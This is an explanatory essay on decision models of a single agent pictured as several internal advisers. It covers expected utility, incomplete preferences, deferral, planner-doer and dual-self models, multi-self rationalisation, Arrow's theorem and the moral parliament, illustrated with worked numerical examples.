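# When to Act and When to Defer: Decision Models of an Agent with Internal Advisers

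## What are internal advisers, and what counts as deferring?

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires should bear on its choices. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything able to deliberate and act. The standard theory gives it one set of beliefs and one scale of values, but real deliberation often involves conflicting ones. Someone considering a job abroad may want the adventure, worry about their savings and have two quite different guesses about what the work will be like. One way to model this is to treat the agent as a committee of internal advisers, which are parts of the agent, real or only modelled, each with its own preferences or beliefs. They are also called sub-agents, selves or delegates. Such a model needs an aggregation rule to turn the advisers' views into one choice. The main candidates are voting, bargaining, averaging and giving every adviser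 a veto.

The agent can also defer, which means that it does not settle the matter itself now. It can leave the matter open, find out more first, or hand the decision to someone else.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. People's choices between bets can reveal their credences. If someone would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on it landing tails, and the prize is the same, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Steele and Stefánsson use this case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) to introduce a theorem Leonard Savage published in 1954, which shows that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, those preferences determine a unique set of credences.

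Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. A ranking of outcomes fixes only the order of these numbers, not the distances between them. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the distances. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If she finds the two equally good when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

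The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. We could equally put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. This causes a problem when we want to add up the utilities of several advisers. Two people can give identical answers to every question about Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam even if one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad of the three. We can't tell from their utilities whose gain is larger, so adding them up requires a further assumption about how the scales line up.

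The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Take an agent that must approve or decline a project. Approval is irreversible. It pays +100 if the project is sound and −150 if it is unsound, while declining pays 0. If p is the agent's credence that the project is sound, then

expected utility of approving = 100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150.

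At a credence of 0.7 this comes to 70 − 45 = 25, so approving is better than declining. The two options are equally good at 0.6, the break-even credence. It is above one half because an unsound project loses more than a sound one gains.

Expected utility theory tells the agent to take the option with the highest such average. Why that average and not some other summary of the outcomes? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a theorem about preferences among lotteries. An agent can count as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

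- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: for any outcome that lies between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two options, with the same probability, does not reverse their order.

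Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges that prompted rival theories: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities matter most for an agent whose advisers disagree, because both cast doubt on completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

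### Options that the agent cannot rank

An agent has incomplete preferences if there are options it fails to compare. For example, Steele and Stefánsson say an agent might reasonably fail to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Incomplete preferences differ from indifference, where the agent compares the options and finds them equal.

A person with a preference gap behaves differently from an indifferent person. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes someone who will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or mushroom for pepperoni. An indifferent person would swap back and forth if swapping were free. If the mushroom pizza comes with a coin, the indifferent person trades the pepperoni for it at once, while the person with a gap may still keep the pepperoni.

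Whether a gap in an agent's preferences is a fault depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, and on that view preferences are always complete, because the agent always ends up doing something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and many of them don't think it is irrational to lack a judgement about some pair of options. They usually require only that the agent could fill the gaps without contradicting itself.

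A common way to represent such an agent is to replace its single credence and utility functions with a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function. Each pair looks much like an adviser. Option A is clearly better than option B if A does at least as well under every pair and better under at least one. If the pairs disagree, the options are unranked.

### Postponing, asking and delegating

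Suppose a student viewed two flats on Monday and can stay in her old room until term starts. She is postponing if she tells both landlords that she will answer on Friday. She is asking if she rings the current tenants about the neighbours and then makes up her own mind. She is delegating if she tells her brother, who knows the city, to pick one and promises to sign for whichever he picks.

Asking, postponing and delegating can each happen without the others. If the tenants are home during the viewing, she can question them and sign ten minutes later, so asking need not involve postponing. She can postpone all week and learn nothing. If her brother can choose within the hour, delegating may be the fastest way to settle the matter. If she hears his opinion but keeps the right to overrule it, she has asked him without delegating the choice.

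The old room is her status quo, which she keeps if she makes no active choice. Staying there until Friday keeps both flats available only if the landlords wait. If one of them signs another tenant on Wednesday, she has in effect turned that flat down by not answering. On Tuesday an observer could not tell whether she was postponing the choice or losing her options, because she would be sitting in her old room either way.

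In *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, Berens and Funke (2020) gave 312 students and doctoral candidates in Germany choices much like hers. They offered "not now" and "neither" as separate answers, which earlier consumer research had often combined into a single no-choice answer. Participants put off 24% of the decisions when the deadline was distant and 2% when it was close. Refusing both options depended mainly on how good they were: participants refused 36% of the unattractive pairs and 1% of the attractive ones. The choices were imaginary, so waiting had no real consequences, but deferral and refusal clearly depended on different things.

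Asking and delegating are just as clearly distinct in medicine. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Information, deliberation, and decisional control preferences for participation in medical decision‐making*, surveyed 328 cancer patients in three hospitals in Guangzhou. Most had a high preference for information (73.2%) and for discussing the treatment (73.8%), but only 37.2% had a high preference for control over the final decision. Even if everyone in that last group also had a high preference for information, more than a third of the sample had a high preference for information without a high preference for control.

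Psychologists tend to classify deferring as avoidance. *The psychology of doing nothing* (Anderson, 2003) groups postponement, inaction and acceptance of the status quo as forms of "decision avoidance". The research described in *UC Research Sheds Light on Why We Avoid Making Decisions* (University of Cincinnati, 2016) uses "decision sidestepping" for relying on a default, delegating, keeping the status quo and repeating an earlier choice. Both terms suggest that someone ought to be making a decision. Decision theory, without that assumption, treats deferring as an option with its own expected utility. Gathering evidence first, for instance, makes sense exactly when it has a higher expected utility than choosing now.

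### Mechanism, description or procedure

Writers who divide one agent into several can mean different things by it, so different evidence would count for or against their claims.

Some researchers use internal advisers to describe a real mechanism. In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) model a conflict between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves who care only about the present. They cite brain-imaging work that links impulsive behaviour and long-term planning to different areas of the brain. If they mean that the two kinds of self correspond to different brain areas, neuroscience could refute that claim. But they add that the model applies equally well to a single self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems.

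An adviser can also be part of an "as if" description that makes no claim about what goes on inside the agent. In Wentworth's pizza example, a committee has two members, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms, and both must consent to any change. Starting from plain cheese, the committee will accept either topping, and from either topping it will move to a pizza with both. It will never trade pepperoni alone for mushroom alone, because one member always objects. The committee therefore behaves exactly like the person with the gap. Wentworth argues that some committee with a unanimity rule can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles, as long as the number of options is finite.

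This is a strong result about how choices can be described, but if a suitable committee can always be constructed, finding one that fits a person's choices is poor evidence that the person contains one. Wentworth also suggests that human behaviour may really come from many negotiating sub-agents, but that is a further hypothesis that would need its own evidence.

Finally, people can set up advisers on purpose, as a procedure for thinking. The best-known case concerns moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right rather than about facts. Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. He called this "a kind of metaphor" and did not think it literally and exactly correct. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the idea into an account in which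 the appropriate choice is the one such a parliament would reach. The procedure should be judged by whether people who use it decide better, so brain scans are not relevant to it.

That is hard to check for moral theories, because nobody knows the correct answers, but easy for factual estimates. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, asked people to estimate percentages, such as China's share of the world's tea production, twice. The second time, some participants simply guessed again, while others answered as a friend whose views were very different from their own. The researchers then averaged each person's two answers.

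Averaging two guesses works best when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. In the first two experiments, this happened for 36% and 42% of the answers when people imagined a friend's guess, against 21% and 18% when they made an ordinary second guess. Yet across all questions, imagining a friend had a clear advantage in only one of three experiments. The advantage depended on how hard the question was. Of the 120 questions, imagining a friend worked better than a second guess on 20 of the 30 hardest in one experiment and 22 in the next, but on only 11 and 9 of the 30 easiest.

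For example, suppose the true answer is 40%. Someone who first guesses 20% and then guesses 50% as the friend averages 35%, a large improvement. But if the first guess is 38% and the friend's is 70%, the average is 54%, which is worse than the first guess alone. An invented dissenter is therefore worth consulting on hard questions, though people often cannot tell beforehand which questions are hard for them.

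### The project and its two advisers

Suppose the agent with the project has two internal advisers, an Optimist and a Pessimist. They agree on what every outcome is worth, so there is no need to align their scales. They disagree only about how likely the project is to be sound.

| | Credence that the project is sound | Expected utility of approving | Expected utility of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
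| Optimist | 0.9 | 75 | 0 |
| Pessimist | 0.5 | −25 | 0 |
| Equal weighting of their credences | 0.7 | 25 | 0 |

If the agent gives the two credences equal weight, it returns to 0.7, where approving is worth 25. Averaging the expected utilities, 75 and −25, also gives 25. Approving remains the better option as long as the Optimist gets more than a quarter of the total weight. Other aggregation rules give different results. If each adviser has one vote, they are deadlocked, and if each has a veto, the Pessimist blocks the project.

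The decision also depends on how long the proposal stays open. If it will still be open next month, the agent can decline today and approve it then, but it can never reverse an approval. If the proposal lapses tonight, declining is also irreversible. There may be a test that would expose an unsound project before it does any harm, or an outside judge with a better record than either adviser. The agent must therefore decide whether to approve, decline, postpone, ask or delegate.

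## Why model one person as several agents?

The Optimist and the Pessimist are not needed to explain this decision, since an agent with a single credence of 0.7 would also approve the project. A simpler model that fits equally well is usually better, so the case for modelling one person as several agents must rest on behaviour that one stable set of preferences cannot produce. Such behaviour is common. People abandon their own plans when nothing unexpected has happened, and some of their choices fit no ranking of the options.

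### Plans that later selves abandon

In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, the economist Schelling (1978) collected examples of people who take measures against themselves, such as having their jaws wired shut, or carrying no cigarettes so that they have to beg for each one. He wrote that such people behave as if they were two, "one who wants clean lungs and long life and another who adores tobacco". In a later lecture, *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, he defined the problem more exactly. The person knows that her preferences about an act will change when the time comes, and that she will then choose differently from how she would if she could settle the matter in advance.

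Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already worked out when such a conflict arises. He imagined someone with a fixed stock of goods to consume over time who knows exactly what the future holds. She multiplies the utility of each future moment by a weight that depends on how far away it is, and picks the plan with the highest total. As time passes, the distances shrink, so the weights change. Strotz proved that she may come to prefer a different plan unless the weight at a delay of t is kᵗ for some constant k. With weights of this form, each extra week of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, so the relative importance of any two dates never changes.

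Suppose she can have a reward worth 60 in week 4 or one worth 80 in week 5. The table shows how much she values each reward at different times, under three formulas compared in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012). V is what a reward would be worth if she received it immediately, and D is the delay in weeks. The numbers in the formulas are illustrative.

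| Value of a delayed reward | Judged in week 0 | Judged in week 3 | Judged in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate: V × 0.9ᴰ | 39.4 against 47.2 | 54 against 64.8 | 60 against 72 |
| Present bias: V × 0.7 × 0.9ᴰ, or simply V if immediate | 27.6 against 33.1 | 37.8 against 45.4 | 60 against 50.4 |
| Hyperbolic: V ÷ (1 + 0.6D) | 17.6 against 20 | 37.5 against 36.4 | 60 against 50 |

With a constant discount rate, she prefers the larger reward throughout. With present bias, every reward that is not immediate loses an extra 30% of its value. Until week 4 this affects both rewards equally, so she plans to wait. In week 4 the smaller reward is immediate, so only the larger one loses the extra 30%, and she switches to the smaller one. With the hyperbolic formula, she switches in week 3, when neither reward is immediate.

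Economists mostly use present bias, which is easier to handle mathematically. But in an experiment Ainslie describes, people who preferred $50 after one year to $100 after three often lost that preference when both payments were delayed by three more years. A hyperbolic curve can produce this switch, but present bias alone cannot, because the payments were two years apart in both cases and none was immediate.

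One of Strotz's recommendations for someone who foresees her own reversal is to bind herself in advance. In week 0, the present-biased person in the table would give up as much as 5.5 units of immediate utility to guarantee the larger reward. Strotz himself did something similar when he had his salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. A person who cannot bind herself should choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out, which in the example means she should stop counting on the 80.

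Strotz was puzzled that people don't commit themselves in advance more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know what she will want next year, or what will be on offer, has reason to pay for more options rather than commit herself to fewer.

Another question is whose preferences should count. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. But he trusted people's choices between distant dates more than their choices between now and later. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, agreed with that judgement but pointed out that nothing in his model supports it. Their example is a man who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner but at dinner time always wants meat. He knows this when he goes shopping, but the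 change of taste gives him no reason to buy fish unless he also thinks his afternoon preference is the right one.

### A planner, a doer and the price of restraint

Shefrin and Thaler dealt with this by adding a part of the person whose job is to make that judgement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed their 1981 model among the contributions for which Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics. The model has one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in his own period and cares only about that period. The planner cares how all the doers fare but cannot spend or save anything directly. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against the person's entire future income and spend it at once.

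The planner can restrain the doer with a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or with guilt. Guilt makes spending less enjoyable, so the doer stops sooner, but he also gets less pleasure from what he does spend. The planner therefore adds guilt only until a little more would hurt the present doer as much as it helped the later ones. A strict rule needs no guilt, but it works badly when there are legitimate exceptions.

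Modelling a person as a planner and several doers helps explain some odd financial behaviour. Shefrin and Thaler observed that many students turned down subsidised loans at 3% interest, even though they could have profited by putting the money in a savings account. Other people borrowed from a bank with their own savings as security, and paid more interest on the loan than the savings earned. An agent with one set of preferences should do neither, but a planner who does not trust the doers might well forbid borrowing or dipping into savings.

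In the dual-self model of Fudenberg and Levine, the long-run self agrees with the short-run selves about what is enjoyable now. It can restrain them, but doing so lowers its own utility. Take the rewards of 60 and 80 again and let the long-run self discount at a constant factor of 0.9. In week 4, waiting for the 80 is worth 72 to the long-run self. The short-run self wants the 60. Suppose that restraining it reduces the long-run self's utility by 30% of the pleasure forgone, which is 18. Waiting is then worth only 54, so the person takes the 60. In week 0, the short-run self gets nothing either way, so the long-run self can commit the person to the 80 with almost no loss. The person's choice reverses even though the long-run self prefers the 80 both times.

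Fudenberg and Levine model a person as two selves, but they prove that, under their assumptions, the game between the selves has the same outcome as a maximisation problem for a single agent who loses utility by resisting temptation. They keep the two selves partly because introspection and physiology can then offer clues to the form of that loss. They also predict that people will spend all of a small, unexpected cash win but save more if the same sum arrives in a bank account, because the self who withdraws money is not the one who later spends it.

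The original model's predictions depended too much on the exact timing of decisions, and even on how many empty periods the modeller inserted between them. *Timing and Self‐Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) shows that this problem disappears if the short-run selves care at least a little about the future.

Ainslie objects to including a planner of any kind in the model. In his view, people often resist a temptation while giving it their full attention, with no help from a separate faculty of will. He explains this as bargaining between a person's successive selves. Each self would like to give in now and have its successors hold out, so they are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The bargain holds because the person treats her present choice as a test case, expecting that if she gives in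 today, she will give in next time as well.

The hyperbolic row of the table shows how this could work. If she faces a single choice in week 4, she values the smaller reward at 60 and the larger at 50, so she takes the smaller. Suppose instead that she will face the same choice ten times, once every five weeks, and expects to treat all ten alike. Always waiting is then worth 109.7 to her, compared with 108.4 for always taking the smaller reward. She still prefers the smaller reward in the first choice, but this is outweighed by her preference for the larger one in the nine later choices, which she sees from a distance.

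This fits Schelling's (1984) advice in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* to draw bright lines and permit no exceptions. A vague rule makes it easy to decide that today doesn't count. But Ainslie accepts that, on his account, even someone who knew all of a person's incentives could not always predict her choice, because it depends on what she expects of herself, and what she expects depends on what she chooses.

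### Choices that fit no single ranking

Choices can also be inconsistent when no delay is involved. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) discusses a diner who picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it offers chicken, steak and frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes can explain both choices, but two rankings can, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may take frog's legs on the menu as a sign that the kitchen can cook a good steak.

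If there are N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain any behaviour. To see why, let b be any option that the person does not pick from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she picks something other than b from some menu, the ranking with that option at the top explains her choice. If she picks b, the menu cannot be the full one, so at least one option is missing. The ranking with the missing option at the top then explains her choice, because b is the best of what remains.

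With ten dishes, then, nine rankings can explain any pattern of choices, even one generated at random. Kalai and colleagues also prove that almost all patterns need the full N − 1 rankings once the number of options is large. They conclude that the more rankings an explanation of this kind uses, the less it is worth. They admit that the count is a crude measure. It takes three rankings to explain someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine if the list has eight wines, although the obvious explanation is simply that she thinks the cheapest is undrinkable.

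The same worry applied to Wentworth's committees, which can reproduce any preferences without cycles. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show how general it is. Even if a researcher specifies exactly how the selves' preferences combine into a decision, the theory typically has no testable implications unless she also limits the number of selves. They derive this from a linear relationship between the number of selves and the choice patterns that a model can explain. Without such a limit, she can keep the theory by adding another self whenever an observation doesn't fit.

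One remedy is to fix the number of selves and what they want before looking at the data. The planner-doer and dual-self models do this, which is why they can make predictions about windfalls and loans. Another remedy is to restrict the aggregation rule.

Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, study people who apply several criteria in a fixed order. For example, an investor might first discard the portfolios that are too risky and then take the one with the highest expected return. This procedure can produce cyclic choices, where someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Such cycles are common in experiments. In one study they cite, 64% of the subjects made cyclic choices at least once among just three options.

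They also describe an experiment in which grey jays had to fetch raisins from tubes. All the birds preferred one raisin 28 cm away to two at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, yet none preferred the one raisin to the three. Two criteria applied in sequence would explain this. A bird first rejects any option with at least two fewer raisins than another, then takes the nearest of those left. This explanation also predicts that a bird offered all three options would choose the two raisins, because the three raisins rule out the single one and the two are nearer than the three.

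Some choices fit no such procedure. Suppose the diner also prefers chicken to frog's legs when those are the only two dishes. Chicken now beats each of the others in a pair, but he orders steak when all three are on the menu. Kalai's two rankings still explain this, but no fixed sequence of criteria can, however long it is. Because chicken beats steak in a pair, the first criterion that distinguishes them must favour chicken, and the same holds for chicken and frog's legs. Neither dish can therefore eliminate chicken when all three are available. Manzini and Mariotti found two conditions that observed choices satisfy exactly when two criteria applied in sequence can explain them. The published version of their paper, *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), also fully characterises the choices that three criteria can explain.

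Voting also makes the model testable. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) models a person who may find several options on a menu acceptable, or none. She accepts an option if more than a certain share of her internal voters endorse it. If she accepts an option from a large menu, she must also accept it from any smaller menu that contains it. One counterexample refutes the model, however many voters it has. But the test is the same whether an option needs a majority or a single supporter, so it cannot show which rule she uses.

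### Are the selves separate systems in the brain?

We cannot tell from choices alone whether the selves exist, because Fudenberg and Levine's two selves behave exactly like one agent with a cost of self-control. Brain imaging seemed to offer independent evidence of an impatient system alongside a patient one. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned people while they chose between smaller, earlier gift vouchers and larger, later ones. Several areas associated with emotion and reward were more active when a voucher was available the same day, while parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay.

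But people also tend to value immediate rewards more highly, so a brain area that responds more to them might be tracking value rather than immediacy. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher separated the two by keeping the immediate reward at $20 and varying the size and delay of the alternative. Activity in much the same areas rose and fell with the delayed reward's value to each person, given how steeply that person discounted the future. A system that responded only to immediate rewards would not show this pattern.

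Ainslie objects instead to the usual explanation that immediate rewards arouse an appetite that overwhelms the patient system. A gift voucher hardly arouses bodily craving, and people procrastinate over dull tasks that arouse no appetite.

Later evidence supports a weaker version of the division. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in self-control. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. This is roughly what we would expect if the brain has one scale of value and a separate capacity to act on it under temptation. A model in which self-control takes effort fits the result better than one in which two selves have different values.

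Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed another kind of division in 2005. In their computational model, one controller computes the consequences of an action step by step, while the other uses values stored from past experience, much like a habit. Each controller also estimates its own uncertainty, and the more certain one selects the action. This explains a well-known finding about rats that press a lever for food. If an experimenter makes the food unappealing after moderate training, the rats press less. After very long training, they keep pressing because the controller that uses stored values has become the more certain one, even though those values are now out of date.

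These controllers have the same objective and differ only in how they estimate it, so they resemble the Optimist and the Pessimist more than a planner and a doer. The controllers may not even be fully separate. In 2011, Daw and other colleagues scanned people during a two-stage choice task and found that a brain signal usually attributed to the habit-like method reflected both kinds of calculation.

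## What happens when internal advisers vote?

A model with internal advisers needs a rule for settling their disagreements, whether or not the advisers correspond to systems in the brain. The most familiar rule is majority voting. May (1954) used it in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* to explain why people sometimes prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

### Majorities that run in a circle

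May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, beauty and wealth. The students compared the partners two at a time, on separate occasions, and could not declare a tie. The table shows how the partners ranked on each criterion.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | X | Y | Z |
| Beauty | Y | Z | X |
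| Wealth | Z | X | Y |

Partner X beats partner Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats partner Z on intelligence and beauty, and Z beats X on beauty and wealth. A student who always picked the partner who was better on two of the three criteria would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, and 17 of the 62 students did.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for these circles. If all the students had tossed coins, we would expect about 16 circles, with about half running in the direction that majority voting predicts. All 17 ran in that direction. The other 45 students chose consistently, as we would expect of people who cared mainly about one criterion.

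May concluded that utility theory cannot describe people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The theory gives each option a number, and A's number cannot be both higher and lower than C's. May presented this result at a 1952 meeting where Andreas Papandreou reported an experiment that found no evidence of circular preferences. Papandreou's students chose between bundles of tickets, such as three basketball games and one concert, or two of each. The two findings are compatible because each comparison involved only two goods, which corresponds to two advisers with one vote each. Two such advisers cannot produce a circle, because an option wins only if both prefer it.

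The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785. When it occurs, each option loses to another, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. The option the agent leaves until last wins. If the agent compares X with Y and then the winner with Z, it ends up with Z. If it starts with Y and Z instead, it ends up with X.

### Arrow's theorem inside one head

Other voting rules avoid circles, but they have faults of their own. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is unavoidable for any rule that turns several rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the standard version, which has five conditions. For internal advisers they are:

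- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the advisers have.
- Ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if every adviser strictly prefers A to B, so does the agent.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no adviser whose strict preferences the agent always shares.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the agent's ranking of A against B depends only on how each adviser ranks A against B.

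If there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five. Majority voting on pairs fails the ordering condition. The Borda count, which gives options points for their place in each ranking, always produces an ordering but fails independence. Suppose two advisers rank four options B, A, C, D and a third ranks them A, B, C, D. With points running from four for first place to one for last, B wins by 11 points to 10. If the third adviser moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although no adviser has changed how they rank A relative to B.

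The dissenter could also have moved B down dishonestly to help A. When critics raised this problem, Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly answered that his scheme was for honest people. Newberry and Ord point out that someone who invents her own advisers can stipulate that they are honest.

In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single person with several conflicting aspects, in a chapter named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. The dictator would then be an aspect she follows whatever the others favour, which makes her a kind of fanatic. If she instead gives up on ordering the options, she may waver between them until time pressure forces a choice. According to Vienneau's *Faustian Agents* (2010), Krause later used "character" to mean a person's method of choosing among the rankings of her aspects.

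### Which condition can a person give up?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, model a person's preferences as a compromise between many influences, most of them social. They don't find Arrow's theorem shocking in this setting, since people plainly violate some of its conditions. They cite experiments in which adding a third option reverses people's preference between two others, which violates the theorem's independence condition.

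However, those experiments test a slightly different condition. They change the menu, whereas Arrow's condition compares cases in which the options stay the same and the advisers' rankings change. The diner who switches from chicken to steak when he sees frog's legs on the menu may have learned something that changes all his advisers' minds about the steak, which Arrow's condition allows.

Leibo and colleagues also accept that preferences can be circular. For example, someone planning a holiday might prefer a beach to the mountains because she values rest, the mountains to a foreign city because she values adventure, and the city to the beach because she values learning. In May's explanation, all the criteria vote on every pair, whereas in Leibo and colleagues' explanation, each pair brings one of the person's identities to mind, and that identity alone decides. This is a plausible description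 of how people choose, but circular preferences can still do harm, because someone who has them might pay for a series of swaps that leaves her where she began.

A milder step is to require strict preferences to be transitive, but not ties. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that, if Arrow's other conditions still hold, there must be a group of advisers who each have a veto. The agent strictly prefers A to B if everyone in the group does, and never if any member strictly prefers B to A. If the group includes every adviser, this is close to the unanimity rule of Wentworth's pizza committee, except that disagreement produces a tie rather than a gap in the agent's preferences.

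The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to the unrestricted domain condition in Arrow's theorem. A society's voting system has to handle any rankings the voters may come to hold. A moral value, she argued, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for weighing values need not handle every combination of rankings. Her point about the theorem is fair, but majority voting can still produce a circle when the rankings are fixed, as it did with May's three criteria.

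Binder (2014) works out one restriction that does help in *Plural identities and preference formation*. She allows an adviser to have no view on some pairs of options, and requires the agent to adopt an adviser's preference on any pair where no other adviser has a view. Even two advisers who never contradict each other can then give the agent circular preferences. If one adviser's only preferences are for A over B and C over D, and the other's are for B over C and D over A, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A.

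Binder rules this out with a consistency requirement. Whenever some adviser prefers A to B and some adviser prefers B to C, at least one adviser must prefer A to C. If the agent then prefers one option to another whenever at least one adviser does and none disagrees, its preferences will be transitive. But it will often have few preferences. For example, May's criteria meet the requirement but disagree on every pair of partners, so Binder's rule leaves all three partners unranked.

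The agent can also give the rule more information than the rankings that Arrow's framework allows. For example, if the advisers grade each option as good, acceptable or poor, the agent can rank the options by their median grades. This satisfies versions of all five conditions, provided the advisers mean the same thing by each grade. Numerical utilities also help, but Amartya Sen showed that they do so only if the advisers' scales are comparable.

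Leibo and colleagues doubt that the advisers' strengths of preference can be compared. A person might belong both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club that favours smoky malts. The group disapproves equally of every brand, and there is no obvious way to weigh its disapproval against the club's enthusiasm for smoke.

### A parliament of moral theories

Moral theories are even harder to put on a common scale. A moral parliament can avoid the need for one by giving each theory delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Bostrom first suggested this in 2006. In Newberry and Ord's version, each delegate has one vote on every motion. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options and agree on compromises. The delegates expect a lottery to settle each motion, with every option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry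 and Ord call this proportional chances voting.

The prospect of a lottery gives every delegate a reason to negotiate. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, 60 delegates who represent the same theory can ignore the other 40. In a lottery, they have a 40% chance of losing. Suppose each side rates its own favourite at 100, a compromise at 80 and the other side's favourite at 0. Without a deal, the majority can expect 60 on average and the minority 40, so both do better by voting for the compromise.

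A real lottery would occasionally select an option that almost every delegate opposed. Newberry and Ord therefore let the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, but then choose the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice, but the agent only imagines the moral parliament, so it can stipulate that the delegates never find out.

### Kira's Dinner

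Newberry and Ord compare the parliament with rival rules using the example of Kira, who must order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She splits her credence between four moral views. Under Human Welfare, only human welfare matters. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but not clams, while Animal Welfare counts both. No Pork forbids eating pork.

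The table adds illustrative numbers for each dish's loss on each view. A dish's loss is how much worse it is, on that view, than the best dish available. A dish is permissible on a view if its loss is 0.

| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Chance that it is permissible | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
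| Linguine with clams | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 50% | 2.4 |
| Lentil curry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 1.1 |

The simplest rule, "my favourite theory", is to follow the theory one has the most credence in. Under this rule, Kira orders the pork pie, although she is 60% confident that this is wrong. This is like giving the largest party in a parliament absolute power.

The result also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. If each version counts as a separate theory, it gets only 9%, so egoism is her favourite theory, even if the act it requires is wrong under all ten versions of utilitarianism.

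"My favourite option" avoids this problem by choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible. Kira orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. If delegates don't make deals or vote tactically, this rule is equivalent to approval voting, in which they vote for every option they find acceptable. But it ignores the stakes, so a slightly less enjoyable dinner counts as much against a dish as the violation of an absolute prohibition.

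"Maximise expected choiceworthiness" extends expected utility theory to moral uncertainty. Choiceworthiness is how good an option is according to a theory, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by credence in each theory. With the numbers in the table, that option is the curry, which has the smallest expected loss. Newberry and Ord give no numbers, but they also think this result is likely. The rule corresponds to range voting, where each delegate scores every option and the option with the highest total wins.

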